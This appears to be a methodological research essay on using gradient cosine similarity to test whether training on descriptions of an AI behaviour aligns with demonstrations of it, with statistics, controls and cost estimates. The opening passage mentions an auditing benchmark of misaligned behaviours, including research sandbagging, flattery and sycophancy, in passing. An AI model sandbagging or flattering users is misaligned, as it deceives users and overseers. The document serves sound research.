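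It is less clear how much of this material is public. When Sheshadri and colleagues announced the benchmark in March 2026, they listed the models, the auditing agent and the evaluation framework as released, and their paper also lists the training data. The auditing-agents account on the sharing site Hugging Face has 53 data sets. They include transcripts for several behaviours, with roughly 1,400 to 1,600 rows each, about half the number of scenarios in the paper. One set is for research sandbagging (deliberately doing research badly), which is not among the paper's 14 behaviours, so these files may belong to an earlier version. We could not confirm that the 40,000 descriptions per behaviour were released, so a researcher should check before planning a study around them. If they are missing, the paper's prompts are detailed enough to generate similar ones.

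### Why the number of behaviours matters most

Of the forty thousand documents, all those about a given behaviour come from a single story and about ten facts. If that story happens to share phrasing or a theme with the demonstrations, every document about the behaviour may share it too, and generating more documents from the same story will not reveal that the overlap is accidental.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow set of documents left a constant shift in the models' internal activations, even on unrelated text. Their analysis suggests that the shift comes from ideas common to all the training documents, and adding unrelated documents to the training set greatly reduced it. They measured activations, but the gradients of documents with a common story probably share a component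 too.

A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a study measures $n$ pairs of documents for each of $k$ behaviours. Let $s_b$ be the standard deviation of the true average cosine from one behaviour to another, and $s_w$ the standard deviation between pairs within a behaviour. If the pairs are otherwise independent, the standard error of the overall average, which is the typical size of its error, is

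$$\sqrt{\frac{s_b^2}{k} + \frac{s_w^2}{kn}}.$$

For illustration, suppose the standard deviation of cosine similarity is $s_b = 0.1$ between behaviour means and $s_w = 0.2$ between pairs within a behaviour. With 40,000 pairs for one behaviour, the standard error of the overall mean is 0.10, nearly all of it from the choice of behaviour. With 100 pairs for each of 14 behaviours, it is 0.027, with only 1,400 pairs in total. A study of one behaviour also cannot estimate $s_b$, so it cannot show how well its result would generalise to other behaviours.

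Using more behaviours also provides more controls. With 14 behaviours, a researcher can compare each description set with the demonstrations of its own behaviour and of the other 13, which gives 14 matched pairs and 182 mismatched ones. If denial raises the cosine in AuditBench, it should do so for both matched and mismatched pairs.

Some of the 14 behaviours overlap. Flattery, deferring to users who are wrong and growing more enthusiastic during a conversation are all ways of pleasing the user. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their auditing agents mistook the growing enthusiasm for sycophancy. Treating these behaviours as unrelated would make the mismatched cosines too high and could hide a real effect. The researcher should therefore group similar behaviours before measuring gradients.

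## Computing the cosine and its baseline

Once the documents exist, the researcher computes one gradient per document and many dot products. This involves several choices, some of which can raise or lower the cosine between descriptions and demonstrations regardless of the behaviour. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) give the most complete published procedure in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. They rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats and compared the gradients of the resulting 35 data sets. They studied question answering, not descriptions of behaviour, but most of their steps apply here.

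### The checkpoint

A cosine describes only one point in training, so a researcher who wants to predict the effect of training on descriptions should compute it on the model just before that training begins.

For the medical example, the gradients should come from a model that can hold a chat but still answers medical questions. A model fresh from pretraining has to learn the chat layout along with the refusal, so layout may account for much of the demonstration's gradient. If a model already refuses and gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.99, that token contributes almost nothing, because each token's gradient scales with the model's prediction error. The gradient then mostly concerns the rest of the wording.

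*LESS*, a method for selecting training data that should help with a target task, first trains the model briefly on a random part of the data, saves a checkpoint after each pass, and adds up the cosines from all the checkpoints (*Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, 2025). This is reasonable for ranking documents, but the total doesn't show whether two sets of documents were aligned from the start or became aligned during training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' result was about alignment that training had produced, so it is better to report the cosine at the starting checkpoint separately and repeat the measurement later in training.

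### The tokens that count

Kim and colleagues computed the loss on the answer alone, while Krasheninnikov and colleagues included the question. A description in an article has no answer, so the obvious choice is to compute the loss on all its tokens. If the loss for a chat demonstration includes only the reply, the description's gradient covers headlines, names and punctuation, while the demonstration's covers only, for example, an apology. Two descriptions could then have a higher cosine with each other than with any demonstration just because of which tokens the loss includes.

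Counting the whole chat has a different drawback, because the demonstration then also trains the model to predict the user's medical question, which shares a topic with the description. If the question has 20 tokens and the reply has 8, for example, 71% of the tokens belong to the user.

One solution is to compute the loss only on the reply in the chat and on the words that state the behaviour in the description, such as "it politely declines". The other words still affect the gradient because the model's predictions depend on them. The researcher should also report a version that computes the loss on every token in both documents, and be suspicious of any result that appears in only one version.

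*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) goes further by computing the loss for every question on the same fixed response, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", regardless of what the model would have said. A small classifier used the cosines between these gradients and category averages to distinguish questions the model answered from those it did not, with 94 to 99% accuracy. Gradients can therefore differ in informative ways even when the loss is computed on identical words, which supports using the same refusal for medical and tax questions.

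Summing the loss over tokens instead of averaging it only rescales each document's gradient, so the choice affects the dot product between two gradients but not their cosine. *LESS* (2024) reports that gradients of the averaged loss have much smaller norms for long completions. When its selection method used dot products instead of cosines, it favoured short texts, and the model trained on them did markedly worse, sometimes worse than one trained on randomly selected data.

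### The weights to include

Kim and colleagues leave out the embedding table, which converts tokens to vectors at the input, and the unembedding table, which converts vectors to token probabilities at the output. The unembedding table could otherwise dominate the cosine. In *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that its gradient is far larger than that of any ordinary layer. In a model with 32 billion parameters, the gradient's squared length was 27.8 times the average for a transformer layer.

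Its gradient also depends heavily on exact words. For one token, the gradient of the output table is the outer product of two vectors. One is the final internal state $h$, and the other is the prediction error $r$, which is the vector of predicted probabilities minus 1 at the correct token. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore

$$(r \cdot r')\,(h \cdot h').$$

$r \cdot r'$ is large if both documents contain "Sorry" where the model assigned it a low probability, but close to zero if one contains "Sorry" and the other "declines". Ran and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence "The cat is sleeping on the blanket." This similarity ranked "Cat food, blanket orders" as a closer match to it than "Feline dozing on coverlet".

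Excluding both tables reduces the effect of shared answer words on the similarity but does not eliminate it, so the control pairs are still necessary. The prediction error $r$ still reaches the remaining layers through the output table $W$, as the vector $W^\top r$, and two documents with the same target word produce nearly the same error signal at the last layer. Kim and colleagues' claim that the exclusion ensures shared answer words cannot drive the similarity is therefore too strong.

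Some studies use far fewer weights. Hinterleitner (2025), in *Select or Project?*, tested whether gradients could match a paraphrased training example to its original among five candidates with similar wording. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, gradients from selected components, often with less than 5% of the weights, did better than the full gradient. However, his algorithm selected the components for their accuracy on the same pairs, which may explain part of the gain. A researcher comparing descriptions with demonstrations should therefore fix the subset before seeing any results. Hinterleitner also points out that dot products, unlike cosines, add up across components. Storing each component's dot products and squared lengths therefore lets the researcher compute the cosine for any subset later, including layer by layer.

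Low-rank adapters are another common choice. An adapter adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. If $G$ is the gradient for the full matrix, the gradient for $B$ is $GA^\top$ and the gradient for $A$ is $B^\top G$. Training usually starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ random, so at first the adapter's gradient is a random compression of $G$. *LESS* and *GradientSpace* train the adapters briefly before measuring. The result then depends on the training data, and if that data included refusals, the adapter may pick up refusals in particular. For a first study, the transformer layers without the two tables are a safer choice.

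### Raw and rescaled gradients

A raw gradient describes a step of plain gradient descent, but Adam divides each entry by $\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is a running average of that entry's squared gradient. If we ignore Adam's momentum (its running average of past gradients), the change in the demonstration's loss becomes

$$\Delta L_{\text{dem}} \approx -\eta \sum_j \frac{g_{\text{dem},j}\; g_{\text{desc},j}}{\sqrt{v_j}}.$$

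We can divide each gradient by the fourth root of $v$ to get a cosine that has this numerator and treats both documents alike. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced TrackStar, which instead divides both gradients by $\sqrt{v}$. This amounts to a simple correction for curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move. LESS rescales the training document's gradient but not the target's, as *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) describes.

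The difference can be large. In this illustrative example, the two gradients are (10, 1) and (10, -1), and $\sqrt{v}$ is (10, 1).

| Scaling | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|
| None | 0.98 |
| One gradient divided by √v (LESS, without momentum) | 0.63 |
| Both divided by the fourth root of v (Adam) | 0.82 |
| Both divided by √v (simple curvature correction) | 0 |

The raw cosine is high because both documents have a large entry on a parameter where most documents have one. Rescaling reduces its weight.

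LESS also includes momentum in the training document's update. Momentum comes from earlier training batches and is the same for every candidate document, so it can raise or lower all the cosines together. A study of descriptions should leave momentum out.

Fuller curvature corrections estimate how the entries of the gradient vary together. *Under the Influence* (2026) explains that TrackStar estimates this from the compressed gradients of both the training data and the queries, and reduces the weight of the 1,000 directions most dominant in the queries. This could remove much of what all chats have in common, but if the queries are all medical refusals, it could also remove the part of the gradient related to refusal. The researcher should therefore estimate the correction from unrelated documents in the same forms.

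*Under the Influence* also warns that such an estimate only loosely follows the true curvature. I would treat the raw cosine as the main result, because it is comparable with the published measurements, and add the Adam version when asking what a real training run would do.

### Compressing the gradients

Ran and colleagues calculate that storing 10,000 gradients from a model with seven billion parameters would take about 140 terabytes at two bytes per number. Most studies therefore compress each gradient with a *random projection*, which maps it to a much shorter vector while roughly preserving dot products.

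The textbook version multiplies the gradient by a large random matrix. For seven billion parameters and 16,384 output numbers, the matrix would have more than 100 trillion entries. *Traceprop* (2026) puts the cost at tens of gigabytes even for a model with one billion parameters and a sparse matrix. Kim and colleagues instead use CountSketch, which needs no matrix. It assigns every parameter at random to one of 16,384 buckets and gives it a random sign. Each bucket then holds the sum of its gradient entries, with their signs applied:

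$$s_b = \sum_{j:\,h(j)=b} \sigma(j)\, g_j.$$

Here $h(j)$ is the bucket for parameter $j$, and $\sigma(j)$ is its sign, +1 or -1. All documents must use the same buckets and signs. In the dot product of two compressed gradients, the terms that pair a parameter with itself have sign $\sigma(j)^2 = 1$, so they sum to the original dot product. The terms that pair different parameters in the same bucket have random signs and average to zero.

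The remaining error depends on the number of buckets $m$. From a result by Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009), in *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning*, the standard deviation for two gradients of length 1 with a cosine near zero is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{16{,}384}} = \frac{1}{128} \approx 0.008.$$

An error of 0.008 is serious for a single pair of documents, whose true cosine may be only 0.02. It matters less for an average over many pairs, because averaging reduces the error. But the error shrinks more slowly than it would if each pair used different buckets, since all pairs share the same ones.

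Weinberger and colleagues also show that the projection is less reliable when a few entries are very large, because a single collision can then distort the result. Ran and colleagues note that normalising after the projection adds a small bias. A simple check is to repeat the calculation with new buckets and compute some cosines exactly.

Researchers disagree about how much information a projection loses. *GradientSpace* attributes the weaker results of a rival method to its projection, which compresses gradients to 8,192 numbers, but the two methods also differ in other ways. Hinterleitner found that projection preserved the overall pattern of similarities well but was worse than selected components at finding paraphrases. Projection has less theoretical support when the dot products are rescaled to correct for curvature, because the standard guarantee for distances does not fully cover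 them, as *GraSS* (2025) points out.

We don't need the projection to compute the mean cosine between two sets. If we scale each gradient to unit length, this mean equals the dot product of the two sets' mean gradients, so we only need to keep one running total per set. For a model with seven billion parameters, each total takes 28 gigabytes at four bytes per number, however many documents the set contains.

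### Why raw cosines are small

Even two descriptions of the same behaviour may have a cosine of only 0.05. Most of a document's gradient comes from its particular words, and with billions of parameters, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. A cosine of 0.02 between a description and a demonstration could therefore reflect substantial overlap.

Suppose each description's gradient, scaled to length 1, is a common signal plus noise:

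$$u_i = \sqrt{c_A}\;\mu_A + \sqrt{1-c_A}\;\varepsilon_i.$$

The unit vector $\mu_A$ is the direction that all descriptions in the set share. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero and is independent across documents, so it averages to zero in the expected cosine between two different descriptions, which equals $c_A$, the *coherence* of the set. Demonstrations follow the same model, with direction $\mu_B$ and coherence $c_B$.

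For a description and a demonstration, the noise terms again disappear on average, which leaves

$$\bar{c}_{AB} = \sqrt{c_A c_B}\;\cos(\mu_A, \mu_B).$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{c_A c_B}$ gives the *disattenuated cosine*, an estimate of the cosine between the two shared directions. Kim and colleagues take the method from Charles Spearman, who introduced it for correlations in 1904.

For illustration, suppose the mean cosine between the sets is 0.02 and the coherences are 0.10 and 0.05. The disattenuated cosine is

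$$\frac{0.02}{\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.05}} \approx 0.28.$$

Another option is to average the gradients in each set and take the cosine of the two averages, which reduces the noise but does not remove it. With $n$ documents, the expected squared length of the average is $c + (1-c)/n$. For 64 documents per set, the two averages have lengths of about 0.338 and 0.255, so the cosine is 0.02 / 0.086, or about 0.23. With 10 documents per set, it would be only 0.12 for the same behaviour. The disattenuated cosine does not depend on sample size in this way.

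The corrected cosine becomes unstable when the coherences are small. If the estimate of the second coherence were 0.02 instead of 0.05, the corrected cosine would rise from 0.28 to 0.45. It can even exceed 1. A study should always report the raw mean and both coherences, and it should not apply the correction if either coherence is hard to distinguish from zero.

### Setting the zero point

Zero isn't necessarily the right baseline for the cosine, because unrelated documents may align a little by being in English. As their baseline, Kim and colleagues used the 280 pairs of data sets that shared neither a task nor a class of answer format. The cosines for these pairs had a mean of -0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.008, so they treated any cosine within 0.02 of zero as no alignment. If these values are disattenuated, as their use suggests, the projection alone would produce about this much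 spread.

Their baseline applies to answers to benchmark questions. A study of descriptions can compute its own baseline from pairs whose behaviours don't match, such as the medical description and the miles answer, provided these pairs have the same two forms as the matched ones.

### When documents share a topic

The correction assumes that noise is independent across documents. This fails if a researcher writes descriptions and demonstrations in matched pairs, for example one of each about earaches. The two gradients in that pair then share a component specific to earaches, which isn't part of either set's common direction.

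Suppose the noise in matched documents has a cosine of 0.05, the coherences are as before, and the sets have no common direction at all. If the researcher compares only matched pairs, the expected raw cosine is

$$\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.95} \times 0.05 \approx 0.046,$$

and the correction turns this into 0.65. That would look like strong evidence of a shared behaviour when the topic explains all of it. If the researcher instead averages over all 64 × 64 pairs, only one pair in 64 has a matching topic and the result is about 0.01. The safest course is to leave the matched pairs out of the main average and report them separately.

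Dependence within a set, such as several descriptions that are near-copies of one another, makes the coherence too high and the disattenuated cosine too low. But if all the descriptions and demonstrations come from one fictional story, the story contributes to the common direction of both sets, and no correction of this kind can remove that contribution.

### Subtracting the mean

*Mean-centring* subtracts an average gradient from each document's gradient before computing the cosine. This is meant to remove what all the documents share, but the choice of average is critical.

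Suppose the mean gradient is (3, 1) for descriptions and (3, -1) for demonstrations. Their cosine is 0.8. If we pool equal numbers of both and subtract the overall mean, (3, 0), from each group's mean, we get (0, 1) and (0, -1), whose cosine is -1. Any two groups of equal size with different means give this result, so the -1 is not evidence about the behaviour.

A better method is to centre the two kinds of document separately. With 14 behaviours, the researcher subtracts the average gradient of all 14 description sets from the gradient of each description set, and does the same for the demonstrations. This removes anything common to all the descriptions, such as an article layout. The cosine then measures how closely what is distinctive about the medical description matches what is distinctive about the medical refusals.

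After centring, a negative cosine means that a description and a demonstration align less than expected from how each aligns with the other sets. It doesn't mean that training on the description makes the refusal less probable, because that depends on the original gradients. Mismatched pairs also stop being an independent baseline, because each description set's centred dot products with the 14 demonstration sets add up to zero. The 13 mismatched ones must therefore average -1/13 of the matched one.

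When the size of the effect matters, for example if the model already refuses most medical questions, the study should also report the unnormalized dot product, both gradient lengths, and whether the loss is summed or averaged over tokens.

### Uncertainty across behaviours

The 4,096 cosines between 64 descriptions and 64 demonstrations of one behaviour are not independent, so the standard error should be calculated from the variation between behaviours. Kim and colleagues similarly average within each benchmark, or pair of benchmarks, and then calculate the standard error across those averages. Their standard error for the pairs may still be too small, because the ten pairs are drawn from five benchmarks, so each benchmark appears in four pairs.

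For descriptions, let $C_{bb'}$ be the disattenuated cosine between the descriptions of behaviour $b$ and the demonstrations of behaviour $b'$. For each behaviour, the researcher computes

$$D_b = C_{bb} - \text{the mean of all } C_{bb'} \text{ and } C_{b'b} \text{ with } b' \neq b.$$

With 14 behaviours, this gives 14 differences. If their mean were 0.10 and their standard deviation 0.12 (illustrative numbers), the standard error would be 0.12 / √14, or 0.032, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.17.

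The differences are not fully independent, because each one uses the other behaviours' documents. A permutation test does not assume independence. The researcher randomly reassigns the description sets to the demonstration sets many times and counts how often the resulting mean difference is at least as large as the mean difference for the original pairing.

### Procedure and cost

The whole calculation, with 64 documents per set, looks like this:

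```
choose checkpoint, counted tokens, weights and scaling
draw random buckets and signs once

for each behaviour b and each kind (description, demonstration):
    for each document:
        g = gradient of the mean loss on the counted tokens
        rescale g if using Adam or curvature scaling
        s = countsketch(g)
        store length(g) and u = s / length(s)
    coherence[kind, b] = mean dot product of different u's in the set

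for each description set b and demonstration set b2:
    raw[b, b2] = mean dot product, leaving out topic-matched pairs
    C[b, b2] = raw[b, b2] / sqrt(coherence[desc, b] * coherence[dem, b2])

for each behaviour b:
    D[b] = C[b, b] - mean of C[b, b2] and C[b2, b] for b2 != b

report mean(D), its standard error across behaviours,
    the raw cosines, the coherences and the gradient lengths
run the permutation test, then repeat with new buckets and signs
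```

Kim and colleagues needed about one hour on a single 48-gigabyte graphics processor for all 35 data sets at one checkpoint of a 7B-scale model. That is 2,240 gradients, or roughly 1.6 seconds each. A study of 14 behaviours that used the nine kinds of document in the medical example, with 64 documents of each kind per behaviour, would need 8,064 gradients and take less than four hours per checkpoint at the same speed. Full-length articles would take longer to process than short answers, so 10 to 20 hours is a more cautious guess. The gradients would take up about half a gigabyte compressed, compared with 113 terabytes uncompressed.

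## Separating shared behaviour from shared words and format

Suppose the procedure gives a mean cosine of 0.06 between descriptions of the medical assistant and chats in which it refuses. Some of this similarity may come from the shared behaviour, but some may come from the words, layout and length of the documents. In the published experiments that vary form and content separately, form has a much stronger effect on gradients than content does.

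### How shared tokens make gradients similar

A language model has an input table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. If "earache" does not occur in a document, changing its row leaves the document's loss unchanged, so the gradient for that row is zero. If the word does occur, the row's gradient is the sum of the derivatives at all the positions where it occurs. The input table therefore contributes

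$$\sum_{w \,\in\, d \,\cap\, d'} g_w \cdot g'_w$$

to the dot product of two documents' gradients. Here $g_w$ and $g'_w$ are the gradients for the row of token $w$, and the sum runs only over tokens that occur in both documents. (Some models use a single table for input and output, in which case its rows also receive the output gradients described below.)

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, used this sum to find influential training examples for text classifiers. Each row's gradient passes through all the layers above and so reflects the context, which means a shared word can either raise or lower the sum. Their example is the word "not" in a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For two examples about disliking something, the dot product for "not" was 0.34. It was -0.12 when the second example used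 "not" in a similar way but had the opposite label, and only -0.05 when "not" was part of "not only".

Yeh and colleagues also found that examples with no ordinary words in common could still align through the special tokens that mark the start and end of every input. Any two chats share similar tokens that mark each speaker's turn, but an article usually has none.

The output table contributes $(r \cdot r')(h \cdot h')$ to the dot product of the two gradients for each pair of positions, where $r$ is the prediction error and $h$ the final internal state, as in the previous section. A token's entry in $r$ is large in magnitude if the token occurs where the model did not expect it, or if the model expected it and something else occurred. Two documents' gradients can therefore align because the same unexpected token occurs in both, or because the model wrongly expected the same token in both.

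Suppose the model assigns the same probabilities to the first word of its reply after a medical question and after a tax question: 0.40 to "You", 0.05 to "A" and 0.01 to "Sorry", with the rest spread thinly over other words. The table shows the prediction errors of two replies multiplied together, token by token.

| First words compared | "Sorry" | "You" | "A" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical refusal ("Sorry") and tax refusal ("Sorry") | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 1.14 |
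| Medical refusal ("Sorry") and medical advice ("A painkiller…") | -0.01 | 0.16 | -0.05 | 0.10 |

The sum, $r \cdot r'$, is large for the two refusals because they begin with the same unexpected word. It is still positive for the refusal and the advice, which are opposite behaviours, because training on either reply makes "You" less probable.

Leaving out both tables removes these terms, but shared words still affect the rest of the dot product. For a weight matrix between the two tables, two positions, one from each document, contribute $(\delta \cdot \delta')(a \cdot a')$, where $\delta$ is the error signal from the layers above and $a$ is the activation from the layers below. A shared next word tends to make the error signals similar, and shared preceding words tend to make the activations similar.

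### Answer format and task

An early experiment, in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022), measured how much of a gradient comes from format within a single data set. The researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model to answer "True" or "False" according to whether one sentence followed from another, and computed gradients for the same questions with correct and shuffled labels. Shuffling keeps the questions and the two possible answers but removes the connection between them.

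At the start of training, the cosine between the two gradients was close to 1, so the model was learning almost entirely to answer in the right format. Shuffling two equally common labels leaves about half of them unchanged, which could explain some similarity but not a cosine this high. After 400 steps the cosine had fallen to about 0.2, and by then the model answered "True" or "False" nearly every time, even to trivia questions. The result supports the earlier advice to use a model that can already hold a chat.

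Kim and colleagues extended the comparison to different data sets. Their five benchmarks cover trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting the output of computer code. They rewrote the questions of each benchmark in seven answer formats, which they grouped into three classes:

| Class | Answer formats |
|---|---|
| Binary judgement | True/False, Yes/No |
| Choice of four options | A–D, 1–4, W–Z, a–d |
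| Structured text | JSON, a standard data format |

For example, a mathematics problem with the answer 109 could become a multiple-choice question offering 109 and three nearby numbers, with "B" as the correct answer. In the JSON format, the model would have to write the number inside a short piece of code. This design lets two data sets share either the task or the format without sharing both.

With 64 examples per data set and the input and output tables excluded, the disattenuated cosine was near 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same class of format and near 0 for the same benchmark in different classes. The gradients for mathematics problems with True/False answers were thus more similar to those for trivia questions with Yes/No answers than to those for the same mathematics problems with lettered options.

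These figures are averages over eight models from four families, with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues also measured ten checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo, ranging from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens of training text, and ten from Pythia. They then followed OLMo through the later training stages that turn it into an assistant. Format had the larger effect throughout, so a model does not just learn format early and then stop adjusting it.

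Format is likely to have a strong effect when answers are short. If the correct answer is "B", the loss may cover only that one token, which is the same whether the question is about arithmetic or history. In that case, the task can affect the gradient only through the model's internal activations. Changing the format also changes what the model has to do. In the JSON version it must calculate 109, while in the True/False version it must judge whether a proposed number is right. The two data sets arguably require different skills, even though they have the same questions.

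Shared answer tokens cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the same-class average includes pairs such as A–D and W–Z, whose answers have no tokens in common. Both data sets in this pair still present four labelled options and require choosing a label.

Averaging over all pairs of examples also hides any similarity specific to one question. A result near zero therefore means that the sets have no common direction, but the gradients for an individual question might still be similar across formats. The common direction is what matters when comparing descriptions with demonstrations, because every document in a set concerns the same behaviour.

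The evidence comes from five English question-answering benchmarks, and JSON is the only format in its class. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the three classes themselves.

### What gradient-based data selection finds

Their result challenges a claim in *LESS*, which ranks training examples by how well their gradients match those of a few examples from a target task. According to the paper, this goes "beyond surface form cues" to find examples that require the same kind of reasoning. In one case, the target was a Bengali question about a passage. A method based on word frequencies and another based on the model's internal states both picked Bengali examples from unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech. LESS picked an English example that also required answering from a passage.

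Language clearly did not determine that choice. But questions about a passage tend to have similar answer formats as well as similar reasoning, so either similarity could explain it. Llama-2-7B scored 2.6 to 3.7 points higher on three benchmarks after training on the selected 5% of the data than after training on a random 5%, so the selection was useful, but again either similarity could be the reason.

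Kim and colleagues examined the data that LESS had selected for these three benchmarks, 13,533 examples for each from a pool of about 270,000. They used a rule-based program to classify the examples by answer format, then compared each format's share of the selection with its share of the pool. The last column of this table is the product of the two columns before it.

| Target benchmark | Its answer format | Share of the pool | Selection relative to the pool | Implied share of the selection |
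|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | Letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | Written reasoning, then an answer | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TyDi QA (passages in nine languages) | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

LESS selected disproportionately many examples in the target's own format in every case, and this pattern was stable across three random seeds. Lettered answers still made up only about 3% of the selection for MMLU, because the pool contained so few. The selection differed more from the pool in answer length. Long free-form answers made up 67.7% of the pool but only about 14% of the MMLU selection, or 0.2 times their share of the pool.

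The program agreed with human labels on 27 of 30 examples, but it missed many answers that contained reasoning. When Kim and colleagues counted everything from the pool's reasoning data set as written reasoning, the figure for BBH fell from 2.4 to 1.7. A more basic limitation is that multiple-choice examples in the pool may test factual knowledge, as MMLU does, so LESS could have selected them for their content. The experiment with rewritten questions is better evidence because it varies format and task independently.

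Kim and colleagues accept that training on data in the right format often improves benchmark scores, but they dispute that reasoning skill explains the improvement. Similarly, two refusals with the same wording may help a model learn to refuse, even if the high cosine similarity between their gradients comes mostly from that wording.

Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, made small changes to the wording or layout of the target examples without changing their content, then checked whether LESS still selected the same training data. For HellaSwag, a benchmark about choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, they changed only the wording of the instructions. The overlap between selections (the number of examples in both divided by the number in either) averaged 22.64% with Llama-2-7B and 18.47% with Qwen3-4B-Base. Two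 random selections of 5% would overlap by about 2.6%, so the gradients still reflected something that the rewording left unchanged. Across five benchmarks, the overlap averaged 48% and 40% respectively, and it increased when they used a single, more stable layer.

Other evidence suggests that gradients do reflect what a response does. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, inspected the nearest neighbours of training examples by hand. Neighbours by gradient often had a similar structure or type of response but few keywords in common. For example, safety refusals appeared alongside answers about the model's knowledge cutoff. Neighbours by text embedding and by internal state also showed this pattern.

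This suggests that two refusals on unrelated topics may well have similar gradients. But refusals tend to be short and use stock phrases, and these informal comparisons controlled for neither. They were also between pairs of responses, not between responses and descriptions.

There is better evidence that training can transfer a skill between topics. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) trained models on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Some training problems shared a solution method with the test problems but not a topic, and others shared only a topic. Across five models, sharing the method gave an average advantage of 10.8 percentage points over sharing the topic, and a second experiment with different topics and methods gave 14.3. The problems that shared a topic were worded more like the test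 problems, so similar wording cannot explain the advantage.

Goudarzi and colleagues did not measure gradients, and worked solutions that use the same method may share phrases and structure even when the problems do not. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that only form matters in training. Form may dominate the cosine while a smaller shared component usefully affects what the model learns.

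### What to expect from descriptions and demonstrations

A description states a rule and a demonstration shows it being followed, so they differ in form by definition. If Kim and colleagues' result extends to them, we should expect a raw cosine near zero whatever the behaviour. The cosine could be near zero even if training on the descriptions would change how the model acts.

That is an extrapolation from answers of a few tokens to whole documents, and no published experiment appears to have tested it. A description may contain hundreds of tokens, many of them about the behaviour, while the answer "B" contains no information about its task. An article and a chat are also both mostly in ordinary English, so they may differ less than "True" and JSON do. The cosines of up to 0.26 between question-answer pairs and documents in *Synthetic Mixed Training* do not establish whether the extrapolation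 holds, because those texts probably shared names and other words as well as content.

The raw cosine is a poor guide to shared behaviour because a high value may come from shared words or format, and training on the description could still change the behaviour when the value is low. It is more informative to change the behaviour while keeping the form fixed and measure how much the cosine changes.

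### Length, lists and topic

To keep the form fixed, the documents must also match in length. Using the cosine removes the effect of length on the size of a gradient, but length can also affect the cosine itself. Suppose each token's gradient is a shared vector $m$ plus independent noise with an expected squared length of $s^2$. Averaging over more tokens reduces the noise, so the cosine between documents of $T$ and $T'$ tokens is approximately

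$$\frac{\|m\|^2}{\sqrt{\left(\|m\|^2 + s^2/T\right)\left(\|m\|^2 + s^2/T'\right)}}.$$

If $s^2$ is 100 times $\|m\|^2$, two 10-token replies have a cosine of 0.09, a 10-token reply and a 1,000-token article have 0.29, and two 1,000-token articles have 0.91, although the shared vector is the same in each case. The disattenuated cosine would be 1 for all three, because dividing by the coherences removes the effect of length. But the noise in real documents is not independent across tokens, so the correction may be incomplete. A description of the miles behaviour should therefore be about as long as the medical description it replaces.

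Lists can cause a similar problem. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers searched harmless data for examples whose gradients matched those of harmful examples. They mostly found lists, bullet points and mathematics questions. In the medical case, the problem is most likely to affect demonstrations of the opposite behaviour, because a model asked for advice about an earache may write a bulleted list, while a refusal is usually a sentence. The researcher should ask the model to give its advice in one sentence, like the earlier reply about ibuprofen.

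The effect of topic is less consistent. *GradientSpace* grouped examples from finance, creative writing, coding and mathematics by the similarity of their gradients. Some groups mostly covered one subject, such as one whose typical words included "stock", "market" and "tax". Others mixed subjects, such as one that combined "function" and "return" with "price" and "calculate". The paper interprets the mixed groups as shared skills, but code and calculations also have distinctive layouts and symbols, which could also have produced these groups.

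Text embeddings correlated poorly with gradients across the paper's 500 sentence pairs, which is evidence against substituting embeddings for gradients. It is weaker evidence that meaning has no effect, because the cosine of a single pair is noisy and noise lowers any correlation. Schoenegger and Roth also found a negligible correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings, using seven models and five kinds of training data.

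The gradients of a medical description and a medical refusal could therefore align partly because the two texts share a topic. Embeddings cannot measure how much of the alignment comes from the topic, so the researcher has to measure the gradient of another description on the same topic.

### Subtracting the controls

The following cosines are invented for illustration. Each compares a set of descriptions with the same set of medical refusals.

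| Description | What it shares with the refusals | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant declines medical questions | General features of the two forms, medical topic, behaviour | 0.060 |
| The assistant gives distances in miles | General features of the two forms | 0.050 |
| The assistant answers medical questions | General features of the two forms, medical topic | 0.055 |

The miles description has a cosine of 0.050 with demonstrations of medical refusals, which it does not mention, so five-sixths of the original 0.060 can be explained without reference to medical refusals. The description of the opposite behaviour reaches 0.055, which suggests that the medical topic and the words used to describe it account for half of the remaining 0.010. This leaves only 0.005 that might be attributed to the behaviour itself.

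The opposite behaviour is the strictest of these controls because little else changes. "The assistant answers medical questions" has the same topic, subject and layout as the original description, and nearly the same words. Anything these features add to the cosine should appear in both measurements and cancel in the subtraction. The miles description can cancel only the part of the cosine that comes from the general form. If the description sets differ in coherence, the researcher should disattenuate the cosines before subtracting them.

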